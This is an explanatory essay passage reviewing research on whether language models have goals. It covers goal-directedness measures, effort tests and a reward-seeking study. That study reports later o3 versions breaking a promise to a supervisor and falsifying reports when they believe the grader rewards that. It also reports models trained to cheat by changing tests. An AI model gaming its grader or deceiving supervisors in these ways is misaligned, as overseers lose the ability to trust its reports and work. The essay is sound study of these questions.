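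A system can rank things consistently without having goals. For example, a spreadsheet that sorts a gallery's paintings by price lets us compare any two of them without ever finding a cycle, but it does nothing to obtain the expensive ones. To learn whether a system has goals, we therefore have to look at what it does.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah on the forum where his essay appeared, accepts that every object maximises some utility function. But it argues that if it is a good idea for you to model something as a utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. Modelling the twitching robot this way is not a good idea, because we had to see the twitches before we could write its utility function.

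*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on a similar idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The measure is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. We give getting the cheese a utility of +1 and missing it a utility of −1. Since a mouse can want cheese without being very good at finding it, the method considers mice of every level of skill. It assumes that the probability of each move is proportional to

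e^(β × expected utility of the move)

where β represents skill. A β of 0 gives random moves, and a very large β gives perfect ones. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction comes from setting β to about 0.69, which gives the two moves probabilities of 80% and 20%. The score is then

average of ln(predicted probability of the move the mouse makes) − ln(1/2)

where 1/2 is the probability that a random guess gives each move. For this mouse, the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

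| Moves towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the maximum score, because the position of the cheese predicts its moves perfectly. The score measures how strongly the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, regardless of whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

The method includes safeguards against Shah's recipe. A system scores zero for any goal that its actions can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues also advise against letting the goal refer to the actions themselves, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation would then get the maximum score. For this reason, they say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as another possible safeguard.

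The researchers tested the method in a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. As they made the goal area larger, even an agent that behaved perfectly received a lower score for pursuing the goal. This is sensible, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of having aimed for it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Even if a mouse reliably finds the cheese, its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or not being hungry. Goals are even harder to identify when there are two mice. If one moves away from the cheese, the other must decide whether the first has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as each mouse reasons about the other. They conclude that a score shows only how well a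 formal model fits the system.

The score depends on which goals the researcher thinks to test, but experiments can separate some of the possibilities. For example, a mouse offered both bread and cheese should often take the bread if it is merely hungry and not looking for cheese in particular. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that changing a system's situation might distinguish real goals from ones that just happen to fit its past behaviour.

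### How fully models use their abilities

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), which Shah co-wrote, uses "goal-directedness" in a different sense, to mean how far a model applies its abilities to a goal that someone gives it. This distinguishes a model that doesn't fully use its abilities from one that lacks them, which a simple test score would not do.

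In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so it needed several for a reliable estimate. The researchers separately tested how well the model could estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the full task.

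The score is

(actual result − random result) / (result expected with full use of abilities − random result)

A tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. If a model should be able to build a 17-centimetre tower, given how well it measures, but builds one of 16.5 centimetres, it scores 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its ability allows.

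Everitt and colleagues ran this and three other tasks on eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height. In some of these, the environment occasionally replaced the model's action with a random one or interrupted the model with an extract from Wikipedia.

Most models didn't use their abilities fully, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each block only once before building its towers. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did much worse than its abilities should have allowed.

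The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But these models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's responses. Competing aims from training, such as keeping answers short, may also lower a model's score. A high score means only that a model works hard at the task it is given, so it is weak evidence of whether the model has goals of its own.

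### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

If a model's stated preferences are goals, the model might work harder to bring about outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

They began by asking the models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and fitted utilities to the answers as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The outcomes involved saving people of different nationalities or religions, saving animals, or adopting political policies. The models' choices were highly coherent, in that utilities fitted to some of them correctly predicted 94% of the others on average.

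Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman compared entries written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking with entries written for one in the bottom third. Three other language models judged each of the 8,400 pairs without knowing which outcome went with which entry.

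| Comparison | How often the first entry won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer against "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote no better for outcomes they preferred. The 95% confidence interval for this result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is probably small. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. But telling the models to make an effort clearly helped in 25 of the 28, so the models could write better and the judges could notice when they did.

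Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several other explanations. The result was the same when the two outcomes differed more in utility, and reasoning mode didn't help on the essays. The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, which suggests that they weren't simply ignoring the sponsor's promise. Training to avoid harmful requests could explain the worse writing, even if the models had no goal of preventing the harm.

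*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models how motivated they are by a task and compares their answers with their choices, effort and performance. The results can be hard to interpret, because a model that reports being motivated by a task may just be predicting that it will do it well. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what winning would achieve.

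Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences of this kind don't act as incentives, and that troubling ones aren't necessarily a safety concern. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, at least for these writing tasks and models. The second is less certain, because a preference can affect a model's decisions without affecting its effort. A model that assessed loan applications might favour applicants of one nationality even if it never wrote a better essay to benefit them. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and co-authors in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

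### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A stronger test is to change a model's beliefs about which actions will achieve an outcome and see whether its actions change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used this test to find out whether models try to please their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. This is usually hard to detect because a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to please the developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

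The researchers separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer single ones, while the other learns the reverse. If each copy uses the marks it believes the grader prefers, the model is probably trying to please the grader.

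The documents described what people or graders wanted, but never showed a model acting on it, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour. The researchers didn't put the information in the prompt because a model might recognise it as a test.

The experiment included a conflict between two parties because an earlier version with only one had failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law and adopted the style, which made it look as if it cared about the law itself.

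Højmark and colleagues checked the improved method by training three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of coding tasks.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and European law. Behaviour changed much less between versions when the conflict was between two of the other parties. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at learning from the documents.

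The most striking results came from a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its coding task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

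| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference in beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports, the difference again affected the late version much more than the early one. In one example the researchers selected, the late version recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that its score would depend on passing tests, and planned to break its promise.

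Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned during training to cheat on coding tasks by changing the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how much the models' coding style followed the grader's supposed preference. The average difference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 afterwards in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

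This is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than a coherent ranking of outcomes is. The late version of o3 acted differently depending on what it believed would earn a reward, much as a robot trying to reach a particular spot would move differently if it started somewhere else. The test didn't require the model to have coherent preferences, and an agent with cyclic preferences about job offers could behave the same way.

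The evidence doesn't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the researchers' definition covers both. Training on the documents might have changed the models in unintended ways. The trend across versions comes from a single training run of one family of models, and other runs could differ. Most of the tasks were short, so the results may not apply to long projects.

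### How much coherent choices should count

We can use Bayes' rule to judge how much each kind of finding should change our minds about whether a model has goals. We multiply the odds that it does by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the finding if the model has goals divided by the chance of the finding if it has none.

The numbers below are only illustrative. "Goals" here means at least one lasting goal that guides the model's actions across many tasks. Each row covers one finding by itself and starts from a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the model has such a goal.

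| Finding | Chance if the model has goals | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New chance that it has goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its choices between outcomes are coherent | 75% | 60% | 1.25 | 24% |
| It works no harder for outcomes it prefers | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 12% |
| Its actions change with its beliefs about what will earn a reward | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |

Coherent choices barely change the estimated chance that a model has goals, because a model without goals could easily make them too, for example by learning a consistent ranking from its training text. Incoherent choices would also be weak evidence, since people have goals and still contradict themselves. With these numbers, incoherent choices would lower the chance from 20% to about 14%.

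How strongly coherence suggests goals depends on how easily something other than goals can produce coherent choices. Someone who put the chance of coherent choices without goals at 10% instead of 60% would get a likelihood ratio of 7.5 and could reasonably raise the chance that the model has goals to about 65%. A preference ranking would be stronger evidence of goals if it also predicted what the model did in unfamiliar situations, especially when acting on those preferences meant doing worse at its assigned task.
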